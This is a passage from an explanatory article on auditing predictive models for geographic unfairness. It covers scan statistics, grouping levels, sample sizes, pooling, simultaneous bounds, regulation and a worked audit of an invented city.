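For comparison, the researchers ranked the cells by how much each contributed to the average variance over partitions, their version of the score that Xie and colleagues proposed. The top 50 cells were all sparse and contained only refusals. The largest, in Iowa, had five applications. Five refusals in a row would happen by chance about 0.8% of the time, which is not remarkable on a map with thousands of cells.

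The paper gives a log-likelihood difference of about 1,000 for the Californian cell and 0.96 for the Iowan one, with a cut-off of 9.6. The first figure matches the formula, but 0.96 counts only a single refusal, $-\ln 0.383$. Five refusals give about 4.79, which is still only half the cut-off, so the conclusion doesn't change.

The second scan used squares of different sizes instead of a grid. The researchers chose 100 centres where applications were concentrated and drew squares of 20 sizes around each, with sides from roughly 10 to 200 kilometres. Of these 2,000 squares, 700 were significant. Because many overlapped and shared applicants, the researchers picked 28 that did not overlap. One near Tampa had 473 applications, and one around Orlando, ten times as wide, had 4,783. A single grid could not have matched the size of both. This selection depends partly on the order in which the researchers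 went through the centres, so another order could give a somewhat different map.

### Synthetic data and crimes in Los Angeles

Sacharidis and colleagues also built two datasets of 10,000 decisions, one fair and one unfair by design. For the fair one, they took locations from the Florida mortgage data and gave everyone a 50% chance of a positive decision. For the unfair one, they spread people evenly over a rectangle and made positive decisions twice as common in the left half as in the right. They averaged the variance between cells over 100 random grids and got 0.0522 for the fair dataset and 0.0431 for the unfair one, so this measure wrongly rated the fair dataset as less fair. The scan classified both correctly at the 0.005 significance level.

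Sampling noise explains the wrong ranking. Rates of two thirds and one third have a true variance of about 0.028, so roughly 0.015 of the unfair dataset's score is noise. The fair dataset's score is all noise, and the noise is larger because people in Florida cluster in cities, which leaves many cells nearly empty. Subtracting the expected noise would probably have ranked the two datasets correctly. The example is therefore a good argument against using uncorrected variances, but a weaker one against averaging over many partitions.

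The third test concerned errors instead of decisions. The researchers trained a model on Los Angeles police records to predict whether an incident was a serious crime, using seven inputs such as the time, the police precinct, the weapon and the victim's age. They then looked only at the 61,266 serious crimes in the test data, 58% of which the model had identified. Five cells in a 20 by 20 grid were significant. One of those with the highest values was in Hollywood, where the model identified only 51% of almost 3,000 serious crimes. The average-variance method instead flagged five cells that each contained a single misclassified crime.

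Chance produces many gaps larger than seven points in sparse cells, but a seven-point gap across 3,000 crimes is strong evidence. It is also better evidence against the model than the mortgage results are against the bank, because it compares only incidents that really were serious.

### What a scan can miss

A scan can find only regions that resemble its candidates. Suppose the model treats 100 people unfairly, with a positive rate of 10% against 50% for everyone else. A candidate that fits them exactly has a $\Lambda$ of about 37. If the closest candidate also contains 300 people whom the model treats normally, the rate inside it is 40% and $\Lambda$ falls to about 8. Square candidates similarly dilute an unfair strip along a railway line. Adding shapes helps, but it also raises the cut-off, because with more candidates a high value is more likely to occur by chance in the fair worlds.

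A map of 52 people in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* shows how the choice of grid can hide a cluster of people with few positive decisions. When the grid divides the map in two, the cell containing the cluster has a positive rate of 0.43, close to the overall rate of 0.46. Four strips in one direction isolate the cluster, but four strips in the other direction cut across it, and each has a rate close to the overall one. An auditor therefore needs to try several cell sizes and grid positions.

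Sparse areas are a harder problem because changing the shape of the regions can't add data. At the mortgage study's cut-off, a cell in which the bank refused everyone would need about ten applications to count as significant. A cell in which it approved everyone would need about 20, because approvals are more common and a run of them is less surprising. A rural area with six applicants could never reach the cut-off, so the scan's failure to flag it is not evidence that the model treats it fairly.

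In dense areas, even small gaps can be statistically significant. With 8,000 applications, a difference of less than 2.5 percentage points would be significant at the same cut-off. An auditor should therefore report the size of each gap alongside the p-value.

A significant difference can also be real but justified. The mortgage data show which applications the bank refused, but not which applicants would have repaid. The Californian applicants may have had higher incomes or smaller loans relative to their homes' values, and the scan did not adjust for either. Sacharidis and colleagues present the flagged regions as places for an auditor to investigate. One remedy is to simulate fair outcomes in which rates can vary for legitimate reasons, but Jafta and colleagues warn that a benchmark that accepts any spatial pattern would also accept the disparity being tested for.

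*Legally-Compliant Spatial Fairness Framework*, a follow-up by Saxena, Mathur and Shahabi, compares pairs of cells instead. According to *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, it looks for pairs whose residents are similar in legitimate respects but differ in a protected characteristic such as race, then tests whether the model treats the two cells differently. The analyst has to decide what counts as similar, and someone could hide unfairness from the test by merging an affected cell with fair neighbours.

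Like shuffling, the simulations treat people as independent, an assumption that Saxena and colleagues say does not hold for spatial data. If neighbours have similar incomes, approvals will cluster more than in the simulations, and the scan will flag more regions than it should.

### People who move between regions

All these methods assign each person to one place, usually their home. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, published in May 2026, extends the scan to the places where people regularly spend time. In its example, a bank approves 60% of applicants overall but only 40% of those who regularly visit a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block. The approval rate among visitors to any one of these places may be normal.

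The method finds where each person stops, ranks the cells of a grid by the number of days on which the person stopped there, and keeps the top eight. Everyone who shares a combination of cells forms a candidate group, even if the cells aren't adjacent. Eight cells allow 255 combinations per person, so the method uses an algorithm that retailers use to find products that customers often buy together. The scan then works as before, except that it creates fair worlds by shuffling the real decisions among people.

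The researchers repeated this on 40 grids, with cells from 50 metres to a kilometre wide and five positions for each size. They limited the width to a kilometre because guidance on scan statistics advises against cells that contain more than half the population.

Sacharidis and colleagues had not measured how often their scan finds unfairness or how precisely it locates the people affected. To measure both for the new method, the researchers simulated ten days of movement by 100,000 people in part of Atlanta. They then created thousands of datasets in which a model treated a known group unfairly. The table shows the combined results from all 40 grids for groups of about 400 people, defined by visits to two places. The last two columns are averages over the datasets in which the method detected unfairness.

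| Gap in positive rate | Datasets in which the method detected unfairness | Share of affected people it flagged | Share of flagged people who were affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45.1% | 67.1% | 59.5% |
| 0.3 | 94.2% | 81.6% | 35.2% |
| 0.4 | 99.8% | 92.6% | 19.3% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 97.5% | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 99.3% | 6.5% |

The method detects large gaps almost every time but misses more than half of the 20-point gaps, which are the same size as the gap in the loan example. The affected group is only 0.4% of the population, so a 20-point gap would have a size-weighted score of 0.0008.

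Larger gaps are easier to detect but harder to locate. At a gap of 0.4, the method flags roughly 1,900 people, including about 370 of the 400 affected. At 0.6, it flags about 6,000. When the disparity is strong, even cells that only partly overlap the affected places become significant, and those cells include many people whom the model treats normally. Combining all the grids makes this worse because it adds such cells at every size. Coarse grids generally detect more unfairness and find more of the affected people, while fine grids locate the unfairness more precisely.

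The researchers therefore recommend using all the grids to decide whether there is any unfairness, then the coarse ones to find the broad area and the fine ones to narrow it. They tried this on one randomly chosen dataset without first checking where they had planted the unfairness. The method flagged three areas, which roughly covered the four places but also extended well beyond them. The researchers note that many of the affected people had other regular stops in the extra territory. That explains why the method flagged it, but an auditor with real data could not tell which part of the three areas had led to the unfair decisions.

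## Choosing and reporting the grouping level

A scan can point to places where a model goes wrong, but the auditor still has to choose the grouping level at which a gap counts as a failure. Statistics alone can't settle that choice, because it depends on where the model's decisions and harms occur, how fine a grouping the data support, and which differences between places are legitimate. The auditor should answer these questions before looking at the errors, and then decide what to publish.

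### Where the decisions and harms fall

An error in a property valuation can cost one owner money, and an error in another owner's favour doesn't repay it. The right groups for auditing such a model are therefore the smallest the data allow. Other decisions depend only on a total. If a city funds school districts according to forecasts of their pupil numbers, errors that cancel out between streets in the same district still leave it with the right budget. The auditor can therefore use whole districts as the groups.

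The right grouping level also depends on the model's inputs. If an insurer's model uses only a customer's ZIP code, it can't distinguish the safest street in that ZIP code from the most dangerous one. Errors within the ZIP code are likely, so the auditor should look at least one level below it.

Different harms can require different grouping levels. *A comparative, multiscalar, and multidimensional study of residential segregation* notes that people meet their neighbours close to home but look for work across a region. In Madrid, Lisbon and Rome, non-Western migrants live in small concentrations scattered around the city, so the study recommends that these cities focus on small areas. In London, segregation persists when measured over larger areas, so action is needed at several scales.

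### How many cases a gap requires

Suppose an auditor knows that the reference rate is 0.5 and wants to detect a region whose true rate is 0.6 or 0.4. A test at the 5% level flags the region if its measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The measured gap varies from sample to sample, so for it to pass that mark 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, which gives

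$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{0.10^2}\approx 196.$$

Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many people. Testing many regions also raises the number of people needed, because the auditor has to set a stricter cut-off to avoid false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the 5% significance level by the number of regions.

| True gap | One region, chosen in advance | 20 regions | 878 regions |
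|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 780 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 10 points | 196 | 370 | 590 |
| 20 points | 49 | 93 | 150 |

These numbers are per region and count only people with the relevant true outcome. If a fifth of a region's residents have that outcome, a test that needs 196 such people needs 980 residents. Comparing two equally large regions takes about 392 such people in each, because both rates are uncertain.

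Under the published Paris definition of equalized odds, a region needs 196 sales in each of five price bands, or 980 in all. The 11,500 sales in the Paris study are enough for at most 11 such regions, fewer than the city's 20 arrondissements. An average arrondissement has 115 sales per band, so only gaps of 13 points or more would be detectable there. An average IRIS area has 13 sales, and even if they were treated as one group instead of being split by price band, only gaps of about 39 points or more would be detectable.

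All these figures assume that cases are independent. If each building contributes $k$ sales whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the auditor should multiply the required number by $1+(k-1)\rho$. With five sales per building and a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises from 196 to about 350.

An auditor with too few cases can add another year of data, accept that only larger gaps will be detectable, or merge neighbouring areas by a rule that does not depend on the errors. In each case, the audit should list any area too small to test as "too few cases to judge" rather than as passed.

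### Borrowing information from other areas

Statisticians have a further option for small areas, *partial pooling*, which combines an area's own figure with the figures from other areas. It belongs to the field of *small-area estimation*. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) traces one of its two main classes of model to a 1979 paper by Fay and Herriot. In its simplest form, the model assumes that the true rates $\mu_k$ vary around an average $\bar\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, and that area $k$'s measured rate $Y_k$ has sampling variance $\sigma_k^2$. The pooled estimate is

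$$\tilde\mu_k=w_kY_k+(1-w_k)\bar\mu,\qquad w_k=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_k^2}.$$

The table shows how a measured gap of −0.20 changes when the true rates are near 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| People with the relevant outcome | Weight on the area's own figure | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| 100 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 400 | 0.80 | −0.16 |

On average over many areas, the pooled figures are closer to the truth than the raw ones. But a small area with a real gap of −0.20 also ends up near zero, because the formula treats it the same way as an unlucky sample. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* points out that the usual methods use a single variance between areas to determine how strongly every area moves towards the centre. A single variance is a poor description of a city where the model works well almost everywhere and fails badly in one neighbourhood,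 which is the case an audit is meant to find.

Pooled figures also distort the curve across grouping levels. With 13 people per area and a true standard deviation of 0.05 between areas, the raw rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 and the pooled rates about 0.02. An auditor should therefore estimate the spread between areas by subtracting the expected noise, as Lum and colleagues do, and use pooled figures only to describe individual areas.

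Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI systems. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, address groups defined by several characteristics at once. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) adjusts each subgroup's results with a regression method from survey statistics, then applies a Bayesian version of the Fay–Herriot model to them. The smoothed figures were more accurate than direct estimates and had better uncertainty intervals. The paper also adds a way to compare competing models, a problem that earlier work on AI evaluation had not resolved. This matters because the choice of pooling model can change a small area's score considerably.

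*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that although Bayesian estimates may be more accurate, they don't support the same statistical and ethical analysis as a confidence interval. This objection has some merit for an audit that could lead to penalties, because a resident of a badly served area might reasonably ask why results from other areas should count in the bank's favour.

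### Bounds for many groups at once

An auditor who publishes a separate 95% interval for each of 100 areas should expect about five of them to miss the true gap. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, show how to compute bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. The auditor bootstraps the data and records, for each resample, the largest difference between any group's resampled gap and its original gap. A high percentile of these differences determines the margin of error.

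Small groups would otherwise dominate this maximum, so the method scales each difference by the group's size. For groups above a chosen minimum share of the data, the margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval. Below that share, halving a group's size quadruples its margin. Cherian and Candès set the minimum at 1% in their experiments. An average IRIS area has about 0.11% of the Paris sales, so its margin would be nearly 80 times that of an area with 1%, and the bound would be useless.

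One demonstration used a model that predicts a range for each case, meant to capture the true value 90% of the time. It tested the model on 1,275 overlapping intervals of a single input that runs from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, the ranges captured the true value at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0% of the time in every interval of length 2. An auditor could make the same kind of statement about every rectangle on a map.

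The guarantee requires independent cases that weren't used in training, a bounded error measure, and a family of groups that isn't too complex; rectangles are simple enough. It also holds only for large samples. In one simulation, all the bounds should have been right at once in 90% of trials, but they were in only 84% with 100 cases and 88% with 1,600. Over the same increase in cases, the share of adequately served groups that the method could certify rose from 15% to 74%. Independence is the least plausible of these assumptions for map data, and Jafta and colleagues note that standard resampling can fail when outcomes are dependent.

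Certifying that a group is within a tolerance requires this strict guarantee, since one mistake can clear a failing model. For flagging groups that exceed the tolerance, Cherian and Candès accept a weaker guarantee that limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are wrong. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $K$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $k\alpha/K$, and flags the groups with the $k$ smallest p-values. On the COMPAS data, with $\alpha$ at 10%, they looked for groups of defendants whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, so the disparity that earlier work had found for Black defendants also affected young defendants more generally.

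*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests the same approach with smaller groups. It splits 1,000 simulated cases among 26 groups, about 38 in each, and combines the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with several ways of computing the p-values. A test the paper calls CEL found more of the real violations than an ordinary t-test, especially when the errors were skewed, as errors in property prices often are.

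### One level or a curve

Research on inequality shows that merging areas shrinks gaps by different proportions in different places, so an auditor's choice of grouping level can change which city or model ranks worst. *Spatial Dimensions of Algorithmic Transparency* (Gupta, Long and colleagues, 2021) proves that many measures of inequality and segregation fall steadily as nested units get larger. *Unified framework for measuring segregation* (2026) proves that using coarser locations can never raise another family of measures.

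Gupta and colleagues measured how segregated the wealthy are in US metropolitan areas. When they used census tracts, Memphis ranked 5th and Louisville 9th. When they used block groups, which are smaller, both areas' scores rose, but Memphis fell to 54th and Louisville to 47th because many other areas' scores rose more. Tallahassee, Florida, fell from 14th to 92nd. Noise may explain some of these changes, since figures for small areas are less reliable.

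A well-known 2015 report, based on tracts, named Tallahassee the most economically segregated metropolitan area in the country on a broader index. City leaders disputed the finding, which also led residents to question a 30-year programme to redevelop poor neighbourhoods. A fairness ranking of lenders or cities calculated at one level could change just as easily at another.

Segregation researchers measure at many levels. *Quantification and visualization of US racial geography* describes the *segregation profile*, which Reardon and colleagues introduced to show how segregation varies with the size of local areas. Segregation usually falls as the areas grow, but it can rise when they are overlapping circles, because the proofs that merging shrinks gaps apply only to nested units. In the suburbs around Amsterdam, *A comparative, multiscalar, and multidimensional study of residential segregation*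 found that the clustering of non-Western migrants peaked at a radius of about 3.5 kilometres. A similar rise in an audit's curve may reveal the size of a real problem area.

Olteanu, Randon-Furling and Clark (2019), in *Spatial analysis in high resolution geo-data*, start a growing region at every point of a city, as the Paris valuation study did at two. They divided the city of Paris into 9,156 squares, 100 metres wide, and compared the share of a migrant group in each growing region with the citywide share. Let $\tau_\delta$ be the radius of convergence for a tolerance of $\delta$, measured as the population a region needs to get and stay that close to the city's average. To avoid choosing a tolerance, they add up the results for all of them:

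$$\Delta=\int_0^{\delta_{\max}}\tau_\delta\,d\delta,$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest difference on that starting point's curve. A high $\Delta$, which they call a distortion coefficient, means that a region has to grow far before it resembles the city. They divide it by its value in the most segregated arrangement possible, so that groups of different sizes are comparable. For Chinese migrants, neighbourhoods in the north and north-east had higher coefficients than the 13th arrondissement, often called the city's Chinatown. Other indices had missed this. The same researchers used coefficients of this kind to study Los Angeles in *Segregation through the multiscalar lens* (2019).

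An auditor could replace the share of migrants with a model's error rate. In the four-district city, a region that starts in District 1 and adds Districts 2, 3 and 4 in turn has gaps of 0.20, 0, 0.03 and 0. If each district has 100 future repayers and the difference is measured as the absolute gap, $\Delta$ is about 47. If the region adds District 3 before District 2, the gaps are 0.20, 0.15, 0.03 and 0, and $\Delta$ is about 58. Districts 2 and 3 are equally close to District 1, so the order is arbitrary. Olteanu and colleagues add equally distant squares in random order, but the order matters less with thousands of squares than with four districts.

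Publishing a whole curve lets readers see whether errors persist over a few streets or half the city, and find the result for the level they care about. It also stops a company from improving its score by choosing a coarse level.

A curve also has drawbacks. Its points are strongly related because they reuse the same people, so eight high values in a row aren't eight independent pieces of evidence. Having more points makes it easier to find a convenient result, and a lawyer can quote whichever end of the curve helps the client. Small areas can expose individuals' data. Most importantly, a regulator may need a yes-or-no decision, which a curve alone doesn't provide.

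These objections are reasons not to use the curve as the test, but they don't justify leaving it out. An auditor can name one level for the verdict in advance and publish the other levels as description, next to the curves produced by shuffling locations. The horizontal axis should show the number of people with the relevant outcome as well as distance. *Multiscalarity in Socio-Spatial Segregation* (2025) lists distance, number of neighbours and administrative unit as the scales in common use. Of these, only the number of neighbours gives much information about noise.

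### Declaring a fair benchmark in advance

In November 2026, Jafta and colleagues published a protocol for audits of decisions about people in different places. It has six steps.

1. The regulator, with experts and affected people, declares which qualifications make two people comparable. By default, the auditor removes the part of each qualification that location explains.
2. The regulator declares what a fair system would look like, including how much outcomes may vary from place to place for legitimate reasons.
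3. The auditor maps the protected group's share of residents and the effect of location on qualifications, without using the decisions under audit.
4. The auditor measures the disparity between comparable people, with its uncertainty. The protocol uses *B-Fair* for this but would work with another measure.
5. The auditor fits the declared fair system to the city being audited, simulates decisions from it many times, and checks whether the real disparity is unusually large.
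6. The auditor reports the verdict together with the declarations, the benchmark and the scope of the conclusion.

The second step also involves choosing a spatial level. The protocol represents legitimate variation with a smooth surface built on a grid of $r$ by $r$ points. With $r=3$, the points are half a city's width apart, so broad differences between parts of the city count as legitimate, but differences between adjacent streets don't.

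The fifth step is necessary because even a fair system scores above zero. *B-Fair* counts pairs of comparable people in which the person from the area with the larger protected-group share gets the worse decision, and weights each pair by the difference in shares. Suppose a system refuses each person with a probability of 0.5. In a quarter of pairs, chance alone will give the worse decision to the person from the area with the larger share. If the average difference in shares is 0.2, this fair system scores about 0.05. In a less segregated city, where the average difference is 0.1, it scores 0.025. A fixed limit of 0.04 would therefore reject the fair system in the first city and allow some discrimination in the second.

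Jafta and colleagues tested the steps on simulated cities of 800 people. Besides the audit that flagged 15.9% of fair systems because it ignored legitimate clustering, they tried one that took its threshold from fair cities without such clustering and applied it to cities with it. The table compares this borrowed threshold with one calibrated to each city. "Known" means the auditor had the true qualifications and the protected group's true share of residents in each place, and "estimated" means the auditor inferred them from the data.

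| Systems flagged | Borrowed threshold | Local calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, known | 21.0% | 6.2% |
| Fair, estimated | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Unfair, known | 68.4% | 43.8% |
| Unfair, estimated | 27.4% | 22.4% |

A larger audit doesn't fix the problem with the borrowed threshold. In separate runs with known quantities, raising the population from 800 to 1,600 reduced the share of fair systems that were flagged from 21.0% to only 17.8%, because the benchmark still differed from city to city.

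Jafta and colleagues picked two of the simulated cities to show that a borrowed threshold, here 0.0441, can lead to mistakes in both directions. City A's system was fair but scored 0.0468, so it would have been flagged as unfair under the borrowed threshold. The protocol cleared it because a fair system there could easily score up to 0.0508. City B's system was unfair but scored 0.0405, low enough to pass the borrowed threshold. The protocol flagged it because the city's own threshold was 0.0396.

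The protocol's main weakness is that it often misses unfairness. In the realistic case it detected about one unfair system in five, so a clean result is weak evidence of fairness. Local calibration also depends on the declaration in step 2. In cities with legitimate clustering, and with known quantities, an audit with $r=3$ flagged 5.0% of fair systems when the sample had 400 people, 6.8% when it had 800 and 10.2% when it had 1,600. The rate rises because the surface only approximates the real clustering, and a larger sample makes the mismatch easier to detect. Jafta and colleagues therefore want auditors to also report the verdict under a coarser and a finer declaration.

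*B-Fair* misses unequal treatment of neighbours, and it also misses a badly treated district whose residents have the same demographic mix as everyone else. The protocol therefore can't replace a comparison of regional error rates, but two of its rules are useful in such a comparison. The auditor should fix the choices before seeing the outcomes and should judge each city against its own benchmark. For example, a limit of 0.05 on regional gaps is far stricter in a city with 100 cases per district than in one with 1,000, because noise alone produces an average gap of about 0.04 in the first city and 0.013 in the second.

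### What the law requires

Existing rules leave the grouping of places almost entirely to the auditor. New York City's Local Law 144 lets employers use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The city's rules, adopted in 2023, require results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by place. An auditor may exclude a category from the main calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and publish the category's size and selection or scoring rate.

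The 2% limit is a share of the dataset, but how much an auditor can learn about a group depends on the number of cases in it. In a dataset of 100,000 applicants, the limit can exclude a group of nearly 2,000, about ten times the 196 needed to detect a 10-point gap. In a dataset of 1,000, it keeps a group of 20. If the limit were applied to places, an auditor could omit every neighbourhood in a city divided into more than 50 neighbourhoods of equal size. A minimum number of cases would be a better rule.

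In 2024, six US agencies adopted a rule on automated valuation models for property. It requires mortgage lenders and firms that package mortgages into securities to have controls that ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulated data, avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples and comply with anti-discrimination law. The rule leaves the details to each firm and does not specify a geographical level, so a firm could test a random sample from a whole state and miss errors that cancel out between neighbourhoods.

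The European Union's AI Act treats certain systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their providers to look for and reduce bias in the data. The text adopted in 2024 addresses geography more directly than the American rules do. Article 10 requires data that take account of the geographical setting in which the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires, and the technical documentation must give accuracy for the specific groups the system is meant for. But the Act doesn't say how large an area should be or how to treat small ones. The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring.

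Jafta and colleagues argue that regulators should standardise the procedure rather than set one numerical limit for disparities between places. A rule for regional audits could require auditors to declare their grouping level, meet a minimum number of cases and report results at neighbouring levels, without prescribing the same map for every city.

### A worked audit report

The invented city of Aldermouth has 32 neighbourhoods in eight districts. Last year 200 homes sold in each neighbourhood, 6,400 in all. An auditor checks a valuation model by counting how many homes sold for more than the model predicted. The auditor publishes four decisions before seeing the results.

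1. A fair model undervalues half the homes everywhere. No differences between places are legitimate, because a valuation is supposed to take location into account.
2. The verdict applies to neighbourhoods, because individual owners bear the losses. For a single neighbourhood chosen in advance, 200 sales are enough to detect a 10-point gap 80% of the time. After a Bonferroni correction for 32 neighbourhoods, the chance falls to about 37%, and an 80% chance requires a gap of 14 points.
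3. The auditor will flag neighbourhoods with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 10%, and certify a neighbourhood only if its whole interval lies within 10 points of a half. The 95% intervals have to hold for all 32 neighbourhoods together.
4. The report will also describe the districts and the two halves of the city.

The last column of the table gives the average gap that only 5% of fair models would exceed by chance.

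| Level | Regions | Sales in each | Average absolute gap | Expected for a fair model | Exceeded by 5% of fair models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods | 32 | 200 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| Districts | 8 | 800 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Halves | 2 | 3,200 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.014 |

The gaps between neighbourhoods are larger than chance would explain, but the gaps between districts and between halves are not. The auditor flags four neighbourhoods, all in the Harbour district.

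| Neighbourhood | Share undervalued | Gap | 95% interval | Partially pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quayside | 64% | +0.14 | +0.03 to +0.25 | +0.09 |
| Ropewalk | 62% | +0.12 | +0.01 to +0.23 | +0.07 |
| Millgate | 39% | −0.11 | −0.22 to +0.002 | −0.07 |
| Cannon Hill | 37% | −0.13 | −0.24 to −0.02 | −0.08 |

Millgate's interval just includes zero, but its p-value of 0.002 is well below the 0.0125 limit for the fourth-smallest of 32 p-values. The procedure allows some false flags, so the evidence for Millgate is weaker than for the other three.

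Harbour as a whole has a gap of only 0.005, with an interval from about −0.04 to +0.05. If the auditor had judged by district, they would have certified Harbour as within 10 points.

The auditor can't certify any neighbourhood. Every interval extends about 11 points in each direction, so even if the measured gap is zero, the true gap could be above 10 points. In the report, the auditor therefore lists the other 28 neighbourhoods as "not flagged" instead of "fair". The auditor also warns that the intervals were calculated as if sales were independent, and would be too narrow if many of the homes were in the same few buildings.

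The auditor recommends that the company look first for information about the waterfront that its model is missing, and repeat the audit with a second year of sales. With 400 sales per neighbourhood, the margin would fall to about 8 points, which is small enough to certify any neighbourhood with a measured gap below 2 points.
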